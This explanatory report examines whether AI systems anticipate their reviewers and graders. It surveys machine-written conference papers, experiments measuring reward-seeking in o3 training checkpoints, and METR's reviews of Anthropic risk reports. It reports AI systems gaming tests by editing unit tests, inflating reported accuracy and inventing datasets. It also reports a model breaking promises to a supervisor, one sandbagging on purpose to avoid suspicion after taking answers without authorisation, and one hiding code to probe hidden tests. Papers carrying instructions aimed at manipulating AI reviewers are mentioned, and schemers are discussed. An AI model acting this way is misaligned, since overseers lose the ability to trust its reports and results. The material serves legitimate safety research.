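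An earlier version of the paper had already been reviewed at an ICLR workshop. Intology says Zochi then improved the design and ran more experiments. If those reviews guided the changes, the ACL version answered objections that people had already made, which doesn't require predicting them. The details of who did what all come from Intology, which was about to offer Zochi to the public.

### Agents4Science

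At most conferences, researchers who use AI heavily have reasons to hide it. Agents4Science, an online conference run by Stanford University and the company Together AI in October 2025, instead required an AI system as first author and used language models as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

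The experts seem to have scored the papers much lower than the models did. On those 79 papers, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini gave by far the highest scores of the three, and if nearly all its errors were overestimates, the experts' average score can't have been above about 3.3. Choosing papers by the models' scores had favoured the ones the models overrated, as happened when CycleReviewer picked the best of 100 papers. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the expert suspected that the authors had shown only the results that worked.

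The authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each stage, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, which implies an acceptance rate of about 12% for these submissions and 21% for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human help. They may be right, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the authors' estimates of their own contribution may be inaccurate.

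Many papers had basic faults. Only 44% of the submissions were free of suspicious references, according to an automated check. Some authors complained that their models invented references and overstated results.

The organisers also found two papers containing instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither. These are the clearest cases here of an attempt to act on a belief about the reviewer. But a human co-author may have added the instructions, and writing them doesn't require knowing what a reviewer would think of the research.

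Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists the reviews, scores and reported level of AI involvement for every paper, including the rejected ones. Researchers can use it to study what reviewers object to in machine-written papers. It is less useful for studying how authors respond to reviews, because the conference had no rebuttal or revision stage.

### Developments in 2026

One of the largest new collections of machine-written papers comes from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 research problems from recent publications at leading venues. The system beat the best human result on 86 of them and wrote a paper about each success. Two automated reviewers rated these papers higher than the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

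Those ratings came from AI reviewers, so they don't show what human referees would think. One of the two was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this reviewer can't be trusted on its own. In that study, reviews that also considered the research artifacts behind each paper revealed three kinds of failure.

Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared the described methods with the code, and verified that all 1,814 references existed. These checks would have caught the AI Scientist's claims about temperature scaling. They are probably better evidence of sound research than a workshop acceptance.

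Undeclared machine-written papers also reach human reviewers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how an editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* questioned people who had submitted suspected AI-written papers. They couldn't answer questions that were easy for anyone who had done the work, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. The declared experiments are therefore a small and unusual part of what reviewers now see, and nobody knows how often undeclared papers get through.

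### Does acceptance show that a system anticipates its reviewers?

Reviewers may accept a paper simply because it reports good research. This is the most natural explanation for the acceptance of *Tempest*, whose method had a measurable success rate, and it requires no knowledge of the reviewers.

A system can also imitate the genre. Language models are trained on many papers and can reproduce their structure and tone, which may be enough for a hurried reviewer. Such imitation is hard to distinguish from anticipating a reader's questions. In its paper on mislabelled data, for example, the AI Scientist wrote that some diagrams were "not shown due to space constraints". Yamada and colleagues took this as a sign that the system recognised the diagrams were missing. Perhaps it expected a reader to ask about them. But human authors often use the phrase, and here it appeared in the appendix, where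 there is usually plenty of room, so imitation seems the likelier explanation.

The AI Scientist's successful paper also suited its venue unusually well. The developers gave the system the workshop's theme when it generated ideas, and their writing prompts included guidelines for a workshop about negative results. The original hypothesis was that the penalty would help. At most venues the penalty's failure would have counted against the paper, but these organisers had asked for negative results, and one reviewer praised the paper's fit with the theme. The theme also makes mistakes harder to notice, because an experiment that fails through a bug or a bad test can look like an interesting negative result. Sakana AI defends its choice by saying that the workshop covered a broad range of topics and that science needs to publish more negative results. Both points are reasonable, but the system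 was following a published description of what the organisers wanted and didn't have to infer anything about its reviewers.

Any anticipation of the reviewers may also have come from the developers when they chose between manuscripts. They are experienced machine-learning researchers who know what reviewers dislike.

The successful paper offers some evidence that the system didn't anticipate its reviewers' objections. They complained that the experiments used only one type of network and only artificial arithmetic, which are among the most predictable objections in machine learning. The AI Scientist's original plan had included machine translation, another language task and comparisons with rival methods, but none of these reached the paper. The manuscript could also have softened the complaint easily by limiting its conclusions, but it didn't limit them enough to satisfy the reviewers. The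 underlying models may still have been able to predict the objections. Some of the planned experiments may have failed or taken too long, and the pipeline's revision steps dealt mainly with page length, figures and typesetting.

### What records would settle it

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind machine-written research. Undark describes tests in which Shah and colleagues gave the AI Scientist-v2 a task with added noise that made perfect accuracy impossible. The system sometimes reported 95% or even 100% accuracy. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, also seemed at times to invent a dataset and report the results as if they came from the original one. An auditor can detect this from the logs but not from the finished paper.

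Experiment logs would show whether the research was competent. To identify the other explanations, researchers would also need every draft, the discarded manuscripts, the prompts and a list of all human edits, and would have to run some comparisons.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Competent research | The results hold up when someone else reruns and checks the code |
| Imitation of the genre | Standard phrases and caveats appear in the first draft and stay the same whoever the stated reviewers are |
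| Fit to the theme | The same manuscript scores lower at a similar workshop with a different theme |
| Human selection | Manuscripts drawn at random score much lower than the ones people chose |
| Anticipation of objections | The system predicts specific objections before review, and its revisions make reviewers less likely to raise them |

Anticipation is the hardest to detect, because an objection the authors have headed off never appears in the reviews. Suppose the system predicts that reviewers will ask for a second type of network, and adds one. If no reviewer then complains, the prediction may have been right, or reviewers might never have cared. Researchers could test this by sending the earlier draft to one group of reviewers and the revised draft to another. If the first group raises the objection much more often than the second, the prediction was right and the revision worked.

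The system would have to record its predictions before anyone reviewed the paper. Researchers should also compare these predictions with the ones it makes for other papers, to allow for stock criticisms.

Researchers could also test whether the system tailors its drafts to particular reviewers by giving it the same results twice, saying once that the reviewers care most about theory and once that they care most about practical use. If the drafts don't change, the system is probably writing for reviewers in general, but if they change in ways that satisfy one group and not the other, it is using what it was told about them. This test has the advantage of not relying on the system's own explanation of why it revised a draft.

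The drafts would also show whether the system solves a predicted problem or hides it. In the example of the shrunken network, the system could choose the amount of shrinking again, this time without the test images, or it could delete the sentence that reveals the problem. A reviewer who saw only the final paper might not know which it had done.

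## What a model believes its grader wants, and whether it acts on it

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader, the process that scores its output during training. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. Versions of OpenAI's o3 often did what they believed a grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers. This tendency, called reward-seeking, grew during training.

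### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend usually behave identically, because graders mostly reward what developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues invented conflicts between the two:

1. They chose two ways of doing the same harmless thing. In the programming language Python, for example, one can build a list with a "comprehension" (a single expression) or with a for-loop that adds one item at a time. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that recovers from errors and code that stops at once.
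2. They chose a rival to the grader, which was either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation that they expected to carry little weight.
3. A language model wrote about 9,200 fictional memos, news articles, papers and other documents. In half of them the grader rewards one option, and in the other half the rival prefers the opposite.
4. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
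5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each copy chose the first option.

The result is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the rival prefers them

The gap can range from 100 percentage points, for a model that always sides with the grader, to −100, for one that always sides with the rival. A model that ignores both preferences would have a gap of 0. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), before averaging over tasks, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as a rise from 90% to 96%.

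The documents described only what the grader and its rival preferred. If they had also described AI models following those preferences, the copies could have imitated what they read.

The documents include a rival authority because an early version without one failed. The researchers first gave each copy documents about only one authority, and their test models' behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One of these models, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model can't make this inference when the documents give the two authorities opposing preferences.

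Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier, but models often don't take such statements at face value. When one such statement conflicted with what the user wanted, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user's way.

The researchers tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method always identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing preference for graders. They may be right, but a method biased towards graders would produce the same result. This version had moved towards users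 compared with the original model, so the method is probably better at detecting changes in reward-seeking than at measuring its absolute level.

### The gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

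The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, whichever authority the grader was in conflict with. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller or uncertain on the other two. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

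Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints were just better at learning or recalling the documents, and rejected this and several other explanations. The small changes for the other authorities don't rule out better learning or recall on their own, because better recall would widen those gaps only if the model already preferred one authority to another.

Using the wrong quotation marks does no harm, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

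| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was about the same as before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. The opposite belief had a much larger effect, cutting broken promises to 9% even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. The model had probably assumed all along that graders reward finished tasks. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the subject more prominent.

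In one example the researchers picked for illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and that an honest answer would fail them. It made the promise and broke it. In a second experiment, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The result was similar, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

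This evidence comes from one training run of one model, and mostly from short, simple programming tasks. The only attempt so far to repeat it on another run, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), found no such effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The study was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments before their own documents reliably changed a model's behaviour. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method didn't work. Even so, it is too early to assume that reinforcement learning always has the effect it had on o3.

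### Models trained to cheat

If the grader gap measures something real, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two such models on programming tasks that rewarded any solution passing the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. The table gives their grader gaps for the choice between comprehensions and for-loops on short Python problems, averaged over the three rivals.

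| Model | Original version | Version trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

None of the documents mentioned editing tests, and the models also followed the grader's supposed preference in loops, so they had learned something broader than one trick. The difference between the two models matches Redwood Research's impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted cheating more thoroughly. The documents' focus on OpenAI's graders and leadership may also have mattered, since another company developed Kimi K2.5.

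Cheating and reward-seeking can occur separately. A shorter account of the research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker can also behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

### Belief, use and misuse

A model can have an accurate belief about its evaluator and not act on it, and acting on it does not necessarily work against the evaluator's purpose. In the shrunken network example, researchers who add the dataset they expect referees to ask for are acting on a belief about referees to improve the paper. If they use what they know about referees to hide the misuse of the test images, they defeat the purpose of the review.

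Højmark and colleagues' experiment mainly measures how far a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. They gave o3 deliberately false beliefs, so the results don't show how well it could work out a real grader's preferences. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader cause its behaviour, so they compared two copies of the model rather than relying on its written reasoning, which often doesn't match what it goes on to do.

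The honesty experiment comes closer to measuring misuse. Developers use graders to get the behaviour they want, and in one condition the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It still gave the grader exactly what the documents said the grader rewarded. Because the model deceived the supervisor rather than the grader, the experiment doesn't show whether it would hide a flaw from an evaluator whose job is to find it, such as a referee or safety reviewer.

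There is separate evidence that models form beliefs about graders without being given them. Højmark and colleagues collect several examples:

- Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
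- In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal representations of the grader. Altering them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using them.
- A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The last example is the clearest case of misuse, because the model predicted what would make an evaluator suspicious and acted to avoid it. But it is a single incident, and the other examples don't show how often the models' guesses about graders were right. Højmark and colleagues note that current models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

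Models can also learn about a grader by inspecting it instead of guessing. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. A model that does this may have very accurate beliefs about its grader without being good at forecasting. Someone writing for human referees mostly can't do this, because there is no grading program to open.

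### From known errors to other known errors

In an experiment at Anthropic, a model applied what it had learned about a grader to new cases, but only within narrow limits. The grader was a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on fictional documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

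The model had therefore learned more than a list of tricks. A rule like "do whatever reward models overrate" would explain its behaviour better. But it had already read about the errors it went on to exploit, so it didn't have to discover any, and they all belonged to the same kind of evaluator. Working out what an unfamiliar evaluator likes, without having read about it, would be a different achievement.

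One could test for wider generalisation by training a model to exploit the errors of reward models, then giving it documents about the blind spots of a different evaluator, such as an engineer who reviews code. If the model exploited those too, it would have learned a general habit of exploiting evaluators. A harder test would leave out the documents, so the model would have to infer the blind spots from examples of the engineer's reviews.

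### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results raise the question of why reinforcement learning would make a model pay more attention to its grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

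The basic idea resembles natural selection. Because reinforcement learning favours the attempts that earned more reward, any trait that is more common among those attempts will spread. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the size of the change. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and relative growth

where relative growth is the factor by which training changes the probability of an attempt. Suppose that 20% of attempts have a trait, and that one round of training makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely and all the others 0.95 times as likely. The trait's share becomes 24%. The covariance is 0.04, which matches the rise of four points.

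*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on small language models. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers gave better actions an irrelevant trait more often than worse ones. The trait still spread, though it never appeared if none of the actions had it at the start. Reasoning about graders may have become more common in o3 the same way, by accompanying something else that earned rewards, such as longer and more careful reasoning, or it may have earned rewards itself.

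Variety matters because a model trained in many environments gets little practice at a trick that works in only one. In an invented example, a model uses a task-specific trick in 10% of its attempts at a task, reasons about what the grader wants in 1%, and does neither in 89%. Each of the 100 rounds of training makes the trick 1.2 times as common as before, and reasoning about the grader 1.1 times as common, relative to attempts that do neither.

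If all 100 rounds are on the same task, the trick ends up about 60,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 20 tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets only five rounds and becomes about 2.5 times as common relative to doing neither. Reasoning about the grader starts out rarer than the tricks and helps less in any one round, but it helps on every task. Over all 100 rounds, it becomes nearly 14,000 times as common relative to doing neither and ends up as 99% of attempts.

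The example assumes that practice at reasoning about one grader carries over fully to the next task. If only some of it carried over, the advantage would shrink, and if none did, the tricks would win again. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

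This argument is weak because reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. Doing what the developers intend also works in every environment where the grader rewards it, and variety alone favors neither strategy. Reward-seeking scores higher where the grader makes mistakes, because only a reward-seeker adapts to them. More accurate graders should therefore help, but they wouldn't remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned, since it would score as well as doing what the developers intend. The o3 run can't test the prediction about variety, because there was no run with less variety to compare it with.

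### Reward-seekers and schemers

A reward-seeker need not have any plan beyond a good score, so the broken promises aren't necessarily a sign of scheming. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which seek the grader's approval for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek it as a means to something else. A schemer is an instrumental reward-seeker that pleases the grader so that its developers won't retrain it or will give it more influence.

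Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A terminal reward-seeker doesn't have to work out, as a schemer does, that good scores now will serve its aim later. This makes terminal reward-seeking the simpler explanation of the o3 results, but the experiment can't rule out scheming, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards as long as the grader has power over them.

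A schemer and a terminal reward-seeker should behave differently once graders can no longer affect what the schemer cares about. The schemer would then have no reason to keep pleasing them. The terminal reward-seeker would still want approval, so its behaviour where there is no grader is hard to predict, and in the extreme case it might try to take control of the reward process. Good results in safety tests could badly mislead the developers of either model. Training the model on the failures they did find might only teach it what they check for.

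One could also reward something a schemer would not want to do. If a grader gave its highest score for a full and accurate account of the model's misbehaviour, a terminal reward-seeker should provide one. A schemer would have to weigh the score against the risk that its developers would use the account to retrain it. It might confess to something minor and leave out the rest, so the developers would need an independent way to check that the account was complete.

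## Would skill at forecasting referees carry over to safety reviewers?

Some of the skill would probably carry over. When METR reviews an AI company's argument that its models are safe, it often objects, as a conference referee might, that a claim is too vague to test, a sample is too small, or the evidence has another explanation. A language model that can predict these objections to papers should also be able to predict them for safety arguments. The other objections a particular safety reviewer will raise are harder to predict, because there are few published examples and reviewers often see evidence that outsiders don't. No published study seems to have measured this transfer directly, so the evidence either way is indirect.

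### What METR objected to

Some AI companies now publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen and argued that the overall risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but listed 12 objections to the argument.

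METR sorts its objections by topic and severity. Those about "analytical rigor" concern whether the reasoning supports a claim, and those about "adequacy of information" concern whether the company has presented its evidence clearly and completely. A minor objection is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant one casts real doubt on some claim, but the main conclusion still holds. A critical one would probably affect the main conclusion.

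METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) uses the same scheme for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also uses it, and covers the danger that Opus 4.6 could take over scientific research and speed it up recklessly. The table counts the objections in the latest version of each review.

| Review | About reasoning | About information | Minor | Significant | Critical |
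|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 13 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 34 objections, 30 are about reasoning. Many of these concern unclear claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on "complex" tasks, and METR wanted to know how complex. METR also couldn't tell which pieces of evidence mattered most, so it didn't know which result, if wrong, would overturn the conclusion. For Opus 4.6, METR pointed out that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. A referee would make the same complaint about a hypothesis that no experiment could contradict.

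Other objections concern thin evidence, and the best example is a staff survey. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well Opus 4.6 works on its own had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer, so the survey is a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

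METR also thought the wording might steer employees towards low answers, since the questions in the key table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Referees of social-science papers often raise points like these.

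Anthropic also relied on untested assumptions. It treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, on the theory that a model would automate AI research before dangerous work in, say, biology. METR considered this likely but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with data comparing the fields. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a dangerous middle case, in which AI systems run all the experiments and people only choose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously even without full automation.

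Safety reviewers often object that a language model might do better on a test because it can tell it is being tested. Most machine-learning papers face no close equivalent, since an image classifier, for example, doesn't do better for that reason. In both sabotage reviews, METR worried that Claude could recognise artificial scenarios, which would make its good behaviour in them weak evidence. A psychologist who referees experiments on people would find this worry familiar, but a model trained only on reviews of image-recognition papers might miss it.

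### Verdicts, drafts and private answers

Forecasting METR's overall verdict has so far required no skill. METR agreed in all three earlier reviews that the risk was low, and it agreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, although this time it thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A program that always predicted agreement would have been right all four times, so only predicting METR's objections can show whether a forecaster understands the reviewer.

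METR can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, because it also uses evidence from elsewhere. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own testing persuaded it, along with months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Conference referees seldom have such outside evidence. If a paper's experiments don't support its claim, referees can recommend rejection without deciding whether the claim is true.

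Safety reviews also change considerably before publication. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, much as authors revise a paper during rebuttal, the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. In the first round on Opus 4.6, METR dropped 6 minor and 2 significant issues after Anthropic's revisions. It settled a few others in private correspondence, so readers of the risk report can't see the answers.

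Private answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated an ability of Opus 4.6. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. In its updated review of the automated-research argument, METR left out the objection about the missing survey response because it expected Anthropic to correct the passage. Someone forecasting the final list of objections would therefore have to predict which ones the reviewers would think of and which the company could answer.

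### Five skills in one forecast

Forecasting objections draws on at least five skills, and there is no reason why they should all carry over equally well.

| Part of the skill | Example with a referee | Example with a safety reviewer | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding real flaws | The researchers tuned their method on the test images | The survey can't tell a 1% chance from a 49% chance | Mostly |
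| Knowing the field's norms | Papers should compare rival methods | Safety arguments should state what would prove them wrong | In part |
| Knowing how common each objection is | "Too few datasets" | "The model may recognise the tests" | Very little |
| Modelling a particular evaluator | A referee always asks for theory | METR distrusts staff surveys for reasons of its own | The method might, but not the knowledge |
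| Knowing the procedure | Scores, a rebuttal and an area chair | Drafts, private questions and redactions | Hardly |

The ability to find flaws should carry over best. Someone who understands why 16 answers on a coarse scale give little information about a small probability will see the problem in a medical paper, a conference submission or a risk report. But finding flaws also depends on subject knowledge, and a model could be good at criticizing statistics but know too little about AI training to question a claim about its effects.

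Safety reviewers are often researchers themselves, so they share some norms with conference referees. Both want claims that match the evidence, and both dislike arguments with missing steps. But novelty matters greatly to a conference and hardly at all in a risk report, so a forecaster trained on ICLR reviews would waste many of its guesses if it kept predicting "limited novelty".

A forecaster has to learn again in each setting how often reviewers raise each objection. This helps with METR's reviews because METR repeats some of its objections. It criticised the 16-person survey in March 2026 and again in May, and in both sabotage reviews it asked for clearer limits on what the model could do. Someone who had read the March review could have forecast part of the May one without following Anthropic's argument. Relying on frequencies learned in one setting can cause errors in another. When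 Konan and colleagues trained versions of PaperScorer on a realistic mix of papers, in which rejections dominate, the models predicted rejection far too often. On arXiv papers, the share of accepted papers that their text model classified correctly was 50 percentage points lower than the share of rejected ones.

Knowing an evaluator's past work can help a forecaster predict its objections. METR doubted that Anthropic's employees could accurately judge the model's usefulness when surveyed, and it cited its own randomised experiments on whether AI makes software developers more productive. Any statistician might have objected to the survey's sample size, but a forecaster who knew about METR's experiments would have had an extra reason to expect the objection about employees' judgement. A model can't learn what particular reviewers tend to object to from ICLR's reviews, because they are anonymous.

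### Data, feedback, stakes and secrecy

ICLR's latest completed round alone produced 76,139 reviews. The three METR reviews in the table contain 34 objections, all from one organisation and all about one company's arguments. METR's later work includes *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but there METR assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing a company's written case. The three reviews are enough to use as examples in a prompt, but far too few for the kind of training that produced PaperScorer.

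The published reviews might also be a biased sample. Anthropic could veto the publication of reviews during the pilot period, and it kept that right for a later one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). If companies vetoed harsh reviews, a forecaster trained on the rest would expect reviewers to be milder than they are. There is no sign that this has happened. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so it would have been noticeable if the review never appeared.

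Feedback is slow in both settings, but slower in safety. A conference announces thousands of decisions at once, and other researchers can later try to replicate an accepted result. A safety reviewer who says a catastrophe is very unlikely will almost always seem to have been right, whether the true chance was one in a thousand or one in twenty. A forecaster can still check predicted objections against the published review, but only a few times a year, and this reveals little about whether the objections were important.

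A company that wrongly concludes its model is safe could contribute to serious harm, whereas a conference that accepts a bad paper wastes some readers' time. Safety reviewers therefore have reason to spend weeks on one document, as METR did, and to ask for more when an answer doesn't satisfy them. ICLR's referees can't interview the authors' colleagues or read their internal files. A forecast based on what a referee would notice in an afternoon may miss problems that a determined safety reviewer would find in two months.

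Secrecy is probably the biggest difference. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a forecaster who guessed the facts therefore wouldn't know how the reviewers had interpreted them.

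Some safety reviews depend less on private evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and they describe their review as fairly lightweight. This kind of review is the closest to ordinary refereeing, so its objections should be the easiest to forecast.

Safety review also has less settled norms than conference review. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on a METR investigation, argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She also argues that companies' claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. If reviewers are still working out what makes a good safety argument, their past objections may be a poor basis for predicting future ones.

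Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that companies can learn from one another, outside scientists can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent. Publishing more evidence would also make evaluators easier to predict, but the benefits seem to outweigh that drawback. Reviewers whose standards are public can still examine evidence that a company didn't choose to present, and hidden standards would leave honest companies guessing too.

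### The case for transfer

The best reason to expect the skill to carry over to safety reviewers is that language models already forecast objections in different fields without special training. In the study by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 anticipated a referee's criticisms about as well as a second referee did, both at ICLR and at Nature-family journals. Biologists and machine-learning researchers have different norms, so GPT-4's skill wasn't specific to one conference.

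Predictions of decisions show something similar on a smaller scale. Without any training on acceptance decisions, Gemini-3.1-Pro did at least as well on Konan and colleagues' arXiv papers as on ICLR's. The arXiv papers came from fields including computer vision and language processing. But these are neighbouring fields with much the same reviewing culture, and a risk report is further from any of them than they are from each other.

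Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. General ability should help with a safety argument, because following a long chain of claims and noticing a missing step is much the same task whatever the topic. A stronger model would therefore probably forecast both referees and safety reviewers better, even if practice with referees wasn't the cause. Any test of transfer has to separate the effect of that practice from the effect of general ability.

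In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and did what the grader would reward in 39–42%. They count as graders both the systems that score a model in training and those that monitor it after release. If training with automated graders has taught a model to consider who will judge its work and what they check, it may well do the same with a safety reviewer.

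But a model can ask the question and still answer it incorrectly, and some of the tests made information about the grader easy to find. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, so the model didn't have to forecast anything.

### The case against

PaperScorer did worse on papers from unfamiliar sources and years. If a predictor does worse when moved from ICLR to other machine-learning conferences, we shouldn't expect it to work on risk reports. PaperScorer also seems to rely partly on surface features such as length, and there is no reason to think that METR raises fewer objections to longer risk reports.

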